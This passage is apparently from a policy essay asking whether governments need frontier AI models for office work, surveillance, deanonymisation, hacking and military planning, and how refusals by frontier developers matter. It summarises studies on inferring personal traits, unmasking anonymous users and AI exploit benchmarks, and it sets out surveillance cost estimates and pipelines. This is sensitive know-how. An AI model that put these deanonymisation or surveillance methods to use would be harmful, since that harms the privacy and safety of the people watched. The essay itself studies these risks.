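GDPval's tasks are tidier than most government work. Each request contains everything the model needs to know, and the tasks involve no conversations or special software. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, which left it to work out more for itself. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve personal data. A benefits officer's job consists largely of handling personal data, using special software and talking to claimants, so models probably became adequate for it later than the table suggests, if they are adequate yet.

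The strongest models were already close to parity with professionals on the government tasks in autumn 2025. But this result rests on only about 25 published tasks, five for each of about five government occupations. Models won more often on tasks that take a professional under two hours than on longer ones.

The grading is another source of doubt. Two experts who compared the same pair of products agreed only 71% of the time, so their judgments were partly a matter of taste. They could also sometimes guess which product came from a model, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, so a finance ministry might sensibly prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score. OpenAI doesn't seem to have tilted the test in its own favour, since a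 competitor's model came first.

Average scores also don't show how bad the worst mistakes are. Experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its attempts as bad or catastrophic, including 3% as catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong). GPT-5 lost or tied about 61% of comparisons, so roughly one product in six was unfit for use, and an agency that sent out 1,000 unchecked might send about 18 catastrophic ones. The time savings in the first table don't account for these mistakes. Older models presumably do worse, which is a bigger problem for agencies that do little checking.

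But an agency can get more out of a model than the basic test did. Better instructions, together with software that made four attempts and picked the best, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. That equals nearly three months of progress at 1.8 points a month, and an agency could use the same methods on an older model.

Agencies will also want AI to do more. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, the State Department's acting chief data and AI officer, said the department was exploring the use of agents. One possible use is organising the moves of thousands of diplomats who change posts every two or three years, a task that involves dozens of computer systems. An old model that writes decent emails may well fail at this, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Older models remain good enough for today's office tasks, but a government that relies on them will have to wait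 longer before AI can handle tasks like this one.

### Are governments a year behind anyway?

Arguably, governments adopt technology so slowly that a supplier's lag hardly matters to them. StateChat needed about a year to get its full security authorisation, and NASA was running a model well over a year old. A government that would have been using a year-old model anyway might not notice that its supplier was six months behind.

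Governments' slow adoption of new models is good evidence that their offices can manage with old ones. But a substitute model also has to wait for approval, so its supplier's lag adds to the fielding time unless the weaker model is quicker to approve.

Approval doesn't always take a year. Once an agency has approved a product, new models can reach its staff almost as quickly as they reach private customers. The State Department could replace Claude within days because StateChat already had its authorisation. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that by early August 2026, government staff could use GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's latest series, through a version of ChatGPT that had already passed the federal security review for cloud services.

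The Pentagon wants the latest AI models in use throughout the department within 30 days of their public release. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange the 30-day deployment with suppliers, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

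The department has struggled to move so fast. In June 2026, ChatGPT was expected to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its three million personnel, in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). The department announced its arrival, along with Grok's, only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay of almost two months was longer than the 30 days Hegseth had allowed for the whole process. But adding a new supplier is harder than updating an existing one, so a fairer test would be how soon Google's new models reach the portal, which already had Gemini.

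Hegseth's deadline doesn't show that office work needs new models. The strategy applies the same deadline to GenAI.mil as to planning strikes, and he justified it by describing military AI as a race against adversaries. But the quality of a clerk's emails doesn't depend on which models adversaries have.

It also requires models free of usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. If every frontier developer kept such restrictions, the Pentagon could not get models that were both the best and unrestricted. A second-tier developer could technically meet both rules by delivering its newest model within 30 days, however far that model was behind the frontier. For office work, the Pentagon would lose little by accepting that model.

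## Do surveillance and censorship need the newest models?

Surveillance and censorship mostly don't need the newest models. Models several years old can transcribe speech, sort messages and guess personal traits from what people write. Identifying who wrote anonymous text required newer models, but by the summer of 2026 open-weight models did it as well as leading closed ones. Using a weaker model hurts an agency most when the agency has little information about each person or must avoid accusing the wrong one.

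### Patel's argument

The best-known argument that refusal can't hold back surveillance for long is in Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 essay, mentioned earlier. Governments can already collect or buy far more data than their staff can review. No agency has enough people to watch every camera, read every message and compare every payment, and AI removes that limit.

Patel supposes that the best models of early 2027 may be able to enable mass surveillance if somebody strips out their safeguards. He expects open models to be able to do the same by late 2027, and certainly by 2028. A government that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all refused could then run an open model that is behind the frontier but "definitely smart enough to note-take a camera feed." He doesn't think more competition among developers would help. The government can put pressure on three leading companies, and if there were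 many, it would only have to find one that was willing.

In the notation used earlier, T is early 2027 and L is between six months and a year. This estimate of the lag favors the companies that refuse, because most measured lags for the leading open-weight models are shorter. If T were February 2027 and the lag eight months, an open model would be good enough in October 2027. An agency that took six months to field it would have it in use by April 2028.

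T is the weak point, because Patel doesn't say what a model has to do before it counts as enabling mass surveillance. His cost estimate also assumes open models that were already on sale in March 2026, which he considered "pretty good". If those models could describe camera footage, T for that job had passed before he wrote the essay, and the 2027 date must refer to something harder, such as following one person through many cameras and databases.

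### What would it cost to watch every camera?

Patel assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that a model processes one frame from each every ten seconds. A frame takes up 1,000 tokens, and an open model that accepts images costs 10 cents per million input tokens. At that rate, the model processes about 3.15 million frames a year from each camera, or 3.15 billion tokens, which cost $315. All 100 million cameras would cost $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion.

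The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are rough.

Patel gives no source for the figure of 100 million cameras. The cost is proportional to the number of cameras, so a city with 10,000 would pay about $3 million a year. Who owns the cameras matters more than how many there are. Most presumably belong to shops, offices and households, and the government would have to obtain the images before any model could process them.

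One picture every ten seconds is enough to record who is sitting in a waiting room, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time and could pass a camera unseen. Analysing one picture a second would raise the bill to $315 billion. However, most cameras show an unchanging scene most of the time, and simple motion-detection software could discard those frames before analysis. If it discarded nine in ten, the bill would fall back to $31.5 billion.

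With some commercial models, an image of roughly 1,000 by 750 pixels uses 1,000 tokens. That is enough detail to note that a man in a red coat came in, but often not enough to read a number plate across the street. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the notes the model writes. If it writes 50 tokens per frame at four times the input price, the bill rises by a fifth.

A hosting company charges ten cents, but an agency that ran the model itself would need enough chips to process 10 billion tokens a second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, so an Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed could process about 25,000 tokens a second. The agency would therefore need some 400,000 of these chips. Very few organisations own that many, so even a government that got the weights for free would probably have needed a cooperative cloud company for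 nationwide coverage in 2026.

Patel says that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which is the top of the range of five to ten times given in *The Price of Progress*. The table also includes a slower rate, in case prices for images fall more slowly than prices for text.

| Yearly fall in price | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Patel) | $31.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $315 million | $32 million |
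| 5 times | $31.5 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $250 million |
| 3 times | $31.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion |

The fall in cost comes partly from newer and smaller models, so an agency gets the saving only if it keeps changing models and somebody keeps publishing them. Network connections, storage and police officers won't get cheaper nearly as fast.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. But an error that large would move the date by only a year at Patel's rate, and by about 17 months at the fivefold rate. Most doubts about his inputs therefore don't undermine his conclusion that cost won't protect people for long.

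Text is far cheaper to process. A censor would pay $10,000 a day at Patel's price to have a model read a billion daily posts of 100 tokens each.

### Transcribing, describing and sorting

Transcription is the oldest of these abilities. OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in September 2022, and anyone can still run it. Patrick McKenzie says in his podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* that transcribing every podcast ever recorded would now cost approximately nothing. But podcasts have good microphones, and a police force listening to bad phone lines in a language with few speakers might need a newer model.

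Describing images came later, though open models could do it by March 2026 at the latest if Patel's judgement of them is sound. That doesn't establish how reliably they describe grainy footage from a street camera. Face recognition uses specialised systems, which governments were buying years before chatbots could process images.

Censorship is largely sorting. A model compares each post with a list of forbidden subjects and lets it through or holds it back. DOGE did something similar with replies to its resignation offer, using Llama 2, which was then 18 months old. Censorship is harder in one respect, because people who know that a censor is reading will invent new code words. This makes it partly a contest task, but staff can add each new word to the model's instructions the same afternoon, so the censor doesn't need a new model for each one.

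### Guessing traits from what people write

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues tested whether language models could work out personal facts that people had not meant to reveal. They labelled 520 Reddit profiles by hand with the writer's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes, then gave the comments to nine models. In one of their examples, a comment mentions getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

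GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 was right 66% of the time in its 70-billion-parameter version and 51% in its 7-billion-parameter version. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers. After commercial anonymising software had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly 55% of the time, down from 86%.

"Right" here means that the model agreed with the labellers, who were partly guessing from the same comments. Unlike the models, the labellers could also look things up and see which forums people had posted in.

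In July 2023 a government limited to open weights would have had a noticeably worse profiler than GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, was almost certainly better than GPT-4. By 2025 research had moved on to automation. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built four AI agents that together collect a user's posts and assemble the profile, with no human in between.

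### Putting names to anonymous accounts

A profile becomes much more dangerous once it is linked to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and usually gave up on the rest. Each search cost $1 to $4, so a government could try a million accounts for a few million dollars.

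For larger numbers of candidates, the researchers split the job into stages. A language model summarises each person's posts, and software picks the 100 candidates with the most similar summaries. A cheap model (Grok 4.1 Fast) then chooses one of them, and a better model (GPT-5.2) checks the choice and gives it a confidence rating. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of 89,000. The table shows the share they matched correctly at two levels of strictness.

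| Method | One wrong name in ten | One wrong name in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing summaries only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With GPT-5.2 checking, little reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With GPT-5.2 checking, much reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Lermen and colleagues varied how long one model reasoned. More reasoning made no real difference to the yield if an investigator would tolerate one wrong name in ten, but raised it by a quarter if the limit was one in a hundred. An agency that tolerates fewer errors may therefore gain more from a better model, though this evidence is indirect because the study did not compare stronger models with weaker ones. The effect also depends on how good the clues are. When they tried to match people only by the films they had discussed on Reddit, more reasoning helped at both error limits, raising the yield from 5.2%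 to 8.5% at one wrong name in ten.

Wen and Li (2026) compared models, including open ones, in *AgentDoxx*. They wrote 822 fictional interviews about using AI at work, each based on the public details of a real person who had once answered questions on Reddit. Direct identifiers were missing or disguised. Each model had to name the real person, and most models could search the web up to ten times.

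The five best configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and the other three used models from Google and OpenAI. The open-weight models' lag on this task had almost disappeared.

Older models did much worse. The table covers only the 143 interviews in which at least one configuration found the right person, so its figures are much higher than those for all 822 interviews. The last column shows results after Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones.

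| Model | Weights | Released | Named correctly | With false details added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | closed | April 2025 | 42% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | April 2025 | 43% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | closed | August 2025 | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | closed | July 2026 | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning | closed | July 2026 | 95% | 46% |
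| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 97% | 57% |

An agency with a good small model from August 2025 would have been nearly as well off as one with a model 11 months newer. An agency still using Llama 4 Maverick would have missed more than half the people. The gap isn't only a matter of reasoning, since GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched off did twice as well as the two models from April 2025, neither of which reasons before answering. (The models also differ in size, which may account for some of it.)

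The last column shows that people can defend themselves to some extent by changing details, but Kimi K3 was the best of all the models at identifying them anyway. Some models treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript and kept the same candidate. People also can't change details in posts that an agency has already copied.

The safeguards that work on closed models don't carry over to open-weight models that an agency runs itself. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anybody, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting stopped naming people altogether, and Kimi K3 nearly did. An agency running Kimi K3 on its own machines would leave the instruction out. It wouldn't need an internet connection to identify the best-known people, since three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the 822 people from memory.

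These people were unusually easy to find because all had publicised themselves, and many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. When Wen and Li ran similar searches on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with names removed, only 43 people, or 3.4%, passed their checks. Wen and Li could search only the web, however, while a government can also search tax files and phone records.

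### Linking records

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. The attacker knows a few of someone's ratings, with slightly wrong scores and dates, and must find that person among 1,000 anonymous customers. In 2008 the attack required a purpose-built algorithm. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 plain instructions and let them write their own code.

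| Ratings known | 2008 algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 91–92% | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |

The 2008 method does as well as GPT-5 with eight ratings, but with only two, GPT-5 is clearly better than both the 2008 method and Claude 4.5. More data can thus make up for a weaker model. A government that holds dozens of records on each citizen can link most of those records with ordinary software, as credit agencies have done for decades. The quality of its AI will matter mainly for people who leave few traces.

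Ko and colleagues also gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked them to find the match. OpenAI's o4-mini found it in 48% of cases, GPT-5 in 85% and Claude 4.5 in 92%. Some of the failures were refusals, so the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5, which is four months newer, doesn't measure ability alone.

### How old a model will do?

For each step, the table gives a model known to have done it. Earlier models may have been able to do it too, so if an agency would accept the error rates above, the lags are minimums.

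| Step | Model | Released | Acceptable lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing clear speech | Whisper | September 2022 | 51 months |
| Inferring traits from posts | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 45 months |
| Sorting short messages | Llama 2 | July 2023 | 41 months |
| Linking records with little in common | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 months |
| Naming anonymous users with few mistakes | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 months |
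| Describing camera images | open models on sale at the time | March 2026 or earlier | at least 9 months |

The leading open-weight models trail the frontier by less than any lag in the last column. So a joint refusal by the frontier developers in December 2026 would not have kept any of these abilities from a government willing to run Chinese open-weight models. A government that insisted on American open-weight models could probably have obtained these abilities too.

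The table leaves out choosing whom to target because officials make that hard decision and the model only applies it. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity imagines a tax authority staffed by AI, and thinks current models are arguably at or near the level needed for much of that work. The authority's leaders could then order large-scale investigations of their political enemies. Nothing available to the model carrying out an audit would show why someone had picked that taxpayer, so each audit would look routine.

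In the past, such a campaign needed many obedient people. According to the Windows on Theory post, one per cent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the Stasi's full-time staff. Officials may leak orders or refuse them. A government that fears its own staff may therefore value a mediocre model that never does either over a much more capable one that sometimes refuses.

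### What states are known to have used

The documented cases come mostly from OpenAI, which publishes reports on accounts it has banned. In February 2025 it described a group, probably in China, whose members had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitors social media. The group claimed the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

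OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that the tool itself ran on other companies' models. One was a version of Meta's Llama, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*. Meta's usage policy for Llama forbids espionage, so Meta had formally refused this use, but it had already published the weights. OpenAI found the project only because the developers had brought their code to ChatGPT, Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*.

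The pattern recurred in October 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* describes plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for political, ethnic or religious content, allegedly for a government client. OpenAI said the accounts had not used its models for the monitoring itself. In June 2026 it banned another group whose requests included help designing monitoring systems (OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026)).

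In the first two cases, the developers seem to have wanted a strong model to build the tool and settled for a different one to carry out the surveillance. This makes sense because a programmer needs the strong model for only a few weeks, while the surveillance runs for years and has to be cheap. A refusal might therefore hurt such a project more during development, although by late 2026 open-weight models could also write this sort of software.

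These cases show that people selling surveillance to a state thought an open-weight model was good enough to sell. They don't show that the tools worked. The claims about protest reports come from a sales pitch, and OpenAI sees only developers careless enough to use its products. OpenAI also has a stake in how people see Chinese AI, and its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company publishes such findings partly to counter "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

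### Do mistakes matter to an agency that answers to nobody?

In individual cases, careless agencies can probably manage with much older models than careful ones, because a secret police force can detain a suspect on evidence that a court would throw out.

This is less true of mass screening. Suppose an agency screens 100 million people to find 1,000 dissidents, and its model wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Its list then includes about a million innocent people, more than any police force can interrogate. A model that wrongly flags 0.1% would reduce that number to about 100,000. So even an agency that doesn't care about innocent people has a reason to want a better model, unless it mainly wants to frighten the population, which it may be able to do by arresting people at random.

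The agency could also check the names a second time. At the $1 to $4 a person that Lermen and colleagues paid, a closer check of a million names would cost $1 million to $4 million. The second check would help less if its model misread the same jokes as the first.

Longer investigations are a stronger reason to want a frontier model. In the tests above, a model typically finished within a few minutes. Tracing someone through years of bank, travel and phone records might take thousands of steps that build on one another, and weaker models fall furthest behind on that kind of work. If Patel's 2027 date refers to such investigations, he may be right that even the best models of 2026 couldn't do them. An agency can avoid part of the problem by using ordinary software to join the records and giving the model only the doubtful matches.

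### Would law or missing data stop it first?

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Patel therefore goes too far in writing that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, a phone company or an email provider. But agencies can often buy similar location data from brokers, and the Windows on Theory post says that governments sometimes "launder" surveillance this way.

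An agency's choice of model hardly matters if it can't get the data, and agencies probably can't get the footage from most of Patel's 100 million cameras today. People have no such protection in a country whose police own the cameras or can order any shop to hand over its recordings.

Governments already hold other data that nobody has had time to read. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them, according to McKenzie. Immigration agents search that database about a million times a year. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a model could read a year's worth for about $800 at Patel's price. A willing supplier would make a big difference here, and an old model would probably be good enough for a first sift.

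### Does a refusal still help to set a norm?

Patel calls Anthropic's refusal valuable and commendable, though he accepts that acts of corporate courage won't solve the problem. He argues that once a government is technically able to watch everybody, the only restraint is a shared political expectation that it won't, and that a public refusal helps to create this expectation. He compares it to the norm against using nuclear weapons that developed after the Second World War.

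The argument is strong where a refusal works by delaying a government, because such a refusal achieves less as the lag gets shorter. A refusal's effect on public opinion or legislators doesn't depend on the lag.

There is some evidence of such an effect in 2026. According to the Windows on Theory post, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data about Americans, and OpenAI would not work with the department's intelligence agencies for the time being. OpenAI signed just after Anthropic's refusal had made the subject front-page news, but it might have asked for the same terms anyway, since Altman said he had the same limits. The contract also doesn't cover the FBI or the immigration authorities, which are more likely to watch Americans than the army is.

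The nuclear comparison is weaker. Everybody would know if a government used a nuclear weapon, but surveillance can go on for years in secret. Patel's own example is the National Security Agency, which collected records of practically every American phone call under a secret reading of the law. A norm against that already existed and did not stop it. The secrecy ended because one contractor, Edward Snowden, saw what was going on and told journalists.

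A government that runs downloaded model weights on its own computers needs fewer analysts and no supplier's engineers on site, so fewer people could report that it had broken a norm. A supplier's refusal is therefore most likely to help where it leads to a law backed by inspections.

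## Which government tasks do need a model at or near the frontier?

Breaking into well-defended computer networks is the clearest example of a task that needs a model at or near the frontier, because the defenders' models keep improving too. Long, unsupervised software work also needed a frontier model in 2026, but mainly because the best models had only just begun to manage it. There is much less evidence on military planning, intelligence and weapons research. No model could yet replace the soldiers a ruler depends on, and that may be the task for which a few months' lead matters most.

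### Kimi K3's results on hacking tests

The Kimi K3 hacking results mentioned earlier come from two tests that the British and American institutes ran in July 2026 and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and models earn points for up to 16 milestones on the way to full control of the target. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder.

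| Model | ExploitBench score | Full control of the target | Average step reached in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 tasks | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 tasks | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 tasks | 11 of 32 |

K3 never got full control in 41 ExploitBench tasks, so its true success rate on such flaws is probably below 7%, while the American models succeeded about half the time. K3's score is still a little under half of theirs because the benchmark also credits partial progress, which is of little use to an attacker.

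The network test is less conclusive. K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is a better guide because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got.

In AISI's earlier tests on the same network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results on AISI's other simulated networks were broadly similar. AISI couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. This matters to a government because its hackers could more easily help a model past a difficult step than supervise it for hours.

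Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a route its designers had put there on purpose. The two institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody directs it and gets it inside. That could still be enough for a government that wants to read the files of a newspaper or an opposition party.

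UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American developers' outer safeguards for these tests, which a government can't do without the developer's help. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. An agency that American developers have refused may well find K3 more useful than a frontier model that blocks its requests.

### How quickly did open models improve?

K3's results were out of date within weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In July, CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which dates from April. If the scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the frontier.

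These scores may not be quite comparable, because Z.ai tested its own model and small differences in method change the result. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment and 24.4% in the joint one.

GLM-5.3 did better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for its model, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both abilities. A government that only wants to find and repair flaws in its own systems needs much less ability to exploit them, so it would probably lose less than an attacker would by using the weaker GLM-5.3.

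### Known flaws and well-defended targets

The strongest evidence that a lagging model can be good enough for hacking is Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Mythos Preview, a frontier model, had earlier built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox repairs without human help, according to Anthropic. It also built eight from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic's weaker models also built some, but fewer, when the company turned off their safeguards.

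Exploiting a known flaw is close to a threshold task because the old software doesn't change. A model that can attack it today can still attack it next year wherever people haven't installed the update. If Mythos Preview could already do this on its release in April, the acceptable lag by December 2026 was eight months, and GLM-5.3 met that standard with months to spare. It isn't exactly a threshold task, because developers sometimes add general protections that make every flaw harder to exploit. Some known flaws are also much harder to exploit than others, since K3 failed all 41 tasks in ExploitBench, which also uses known flaws.

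Such an attack works only until the target installs the update that blocks it, which a careful target may do within days. Against such a target, a frontier model that builds the attack in an hour has an advantage over an older one that takes a week, but it has no such advantage against an office that hasn't updated its computers since last year.

A well-defended target also looks for flaws nobody knows about yet, so an attacker has to find ones the target hasn't already found. Suppose a browser has 100 undiscovered flaws, of which a frontier model can find 80 and an older model 60. If nobody has searched the browser, an attacker with the older model can find 60 flaws, which is more than any attacker needs. But if the browser's developers have already used the frontier model to find and repair its 80, and those include the older model's 60, the same attacker finds nothing.

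Some defenders have begun to work like this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used the same model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job the company says would once have taken a larger team months.

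The example exaggerates the older model's disadvantage in two ways. Different models probably find somewhat different flaws, so the 60 won't all be among the 80. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, and until they do, attackers with older models can still find many of them. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic didn't publish how serious they were or how many had been repaired, and it expects checking them to become a bottleneck.

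### How officials behaved when they wanted Mythos

US officials treated Mythos as hard to replace. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos a "separate national security moment", according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department and spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One of them said that other parts of the department used it too. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, was not among the more than 40 organisations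 with access.

| Government body | Known access to Mythos models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview by April; parts lost Mythos 5 in June; experimental use reported in August |
| CAISI (US testing institute) | Reportedly testing by April |
| CISA (US civilian cyber defence) | None in April |
| British intelligence | Through AISI by April |
| Other US public-sector cyber teams | Mythos 5.2 from about December, after Anthropic's approval |

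The NSA seems to have wanted Mythos for attack as well as defence. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation. Anthropic's published exceptions for governments don't lift its ban on malicious cyber operations, so if the report is right, the company either doesn't count the NSA's work as malicious or made a separate agreement.

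In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, which cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. Those parts of the agency may have kept older versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Within days, the government let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

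By August the NSA had permission to use several versions experimentally. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency was testing American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would be "unilateral disarmament".

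This is good evidence that officials valued the best model for cyber work more than they wanted to punish its maker, but weaker evidence of how much better Mythos was. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks.

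Officials wanted Mythos, but they didn't want everything else Anthropic sells. In November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). So the department was willing to do without Anthropic where other frontier developers could supply a comparable model, while one of its agencies kept Mythos, which was the hardest model to match.

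### Military planning and intelligence

The US military uses AI for planning, logistics and choosing targets. Republic World reported that Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools because they thought the alternatives were inferior. They gave no measurements, and people often prefer the tool they already know. The alternatives came mostly from other frontier developers, so the complaint suggests that users notice even modest differences. It doesn't show whether a model eight months older would have failed. The Pentagon's move to other suppliers doesn't show this either, because Vincent describes the replacements as frontier models tuned for military use.

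Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude was allegedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. If so, a model available in January was good enough for that work, which suggests that by December a supplier could be at least 11 months behind the frontier and still do it. But Claude may only have summarised reports.

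Much of planning looks like a threshold task. An officer who has to get 500 lorries to a port by Friday needs a workable timetable, and the opponent's AI doesn't affect whether the timetable works. Deciding where to attack is different if the enemy also plans with AI and can change its positions overnight. The side with the better model might produce a sound plan in two hours while the other takes six, and the slower side's plan would be based on positions the enemy had already left. This advantage depends on planning being the main source of delay. If moving the troops takes three days, saving four hours of planning makes little difference.

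In intelligence analysis, older models already translate and summarise intercepted messages well. Detecting messages that a rival has planted is a contest with that rival, and the agency is at a disadvantage if the forgeries were written with a newer model than the one checking them. It can reduce this disadvantage by comparing the messages with satellite pictures or human sources that the rival can't easily fake. An agency that relies entirely on intercepted text would have more reason to insist on a frontier model.

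These arguments are based on the nature of the work. To determine how much a lag matters, someone would have to give an older and a newer model the same planning or intelligence problem and compare the results. The accounts of the Pentagon's switch contain no such comparison.

### Weapons research and long software projects

Governments do face a refusal in weapons research, because Anthropic's policy forbids using its models to design weapons. Michael complained about this in November, saying the companies in his supply chain develop weapons.

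A lag probably matters less for a long research programme than for hacking. If a supplier stays L months behind, each improvement in AI reaches the laboratory L months late, so the programme finishes at most L months late. A ten-year missile programme with an eight-month lag would therefore take at most about 7% longer. The delay would be shorter if the programme spent most of its time building and testing hardware. Even eight months could matter in an arms race, but only if the side that finished first could use its advantage in that time.

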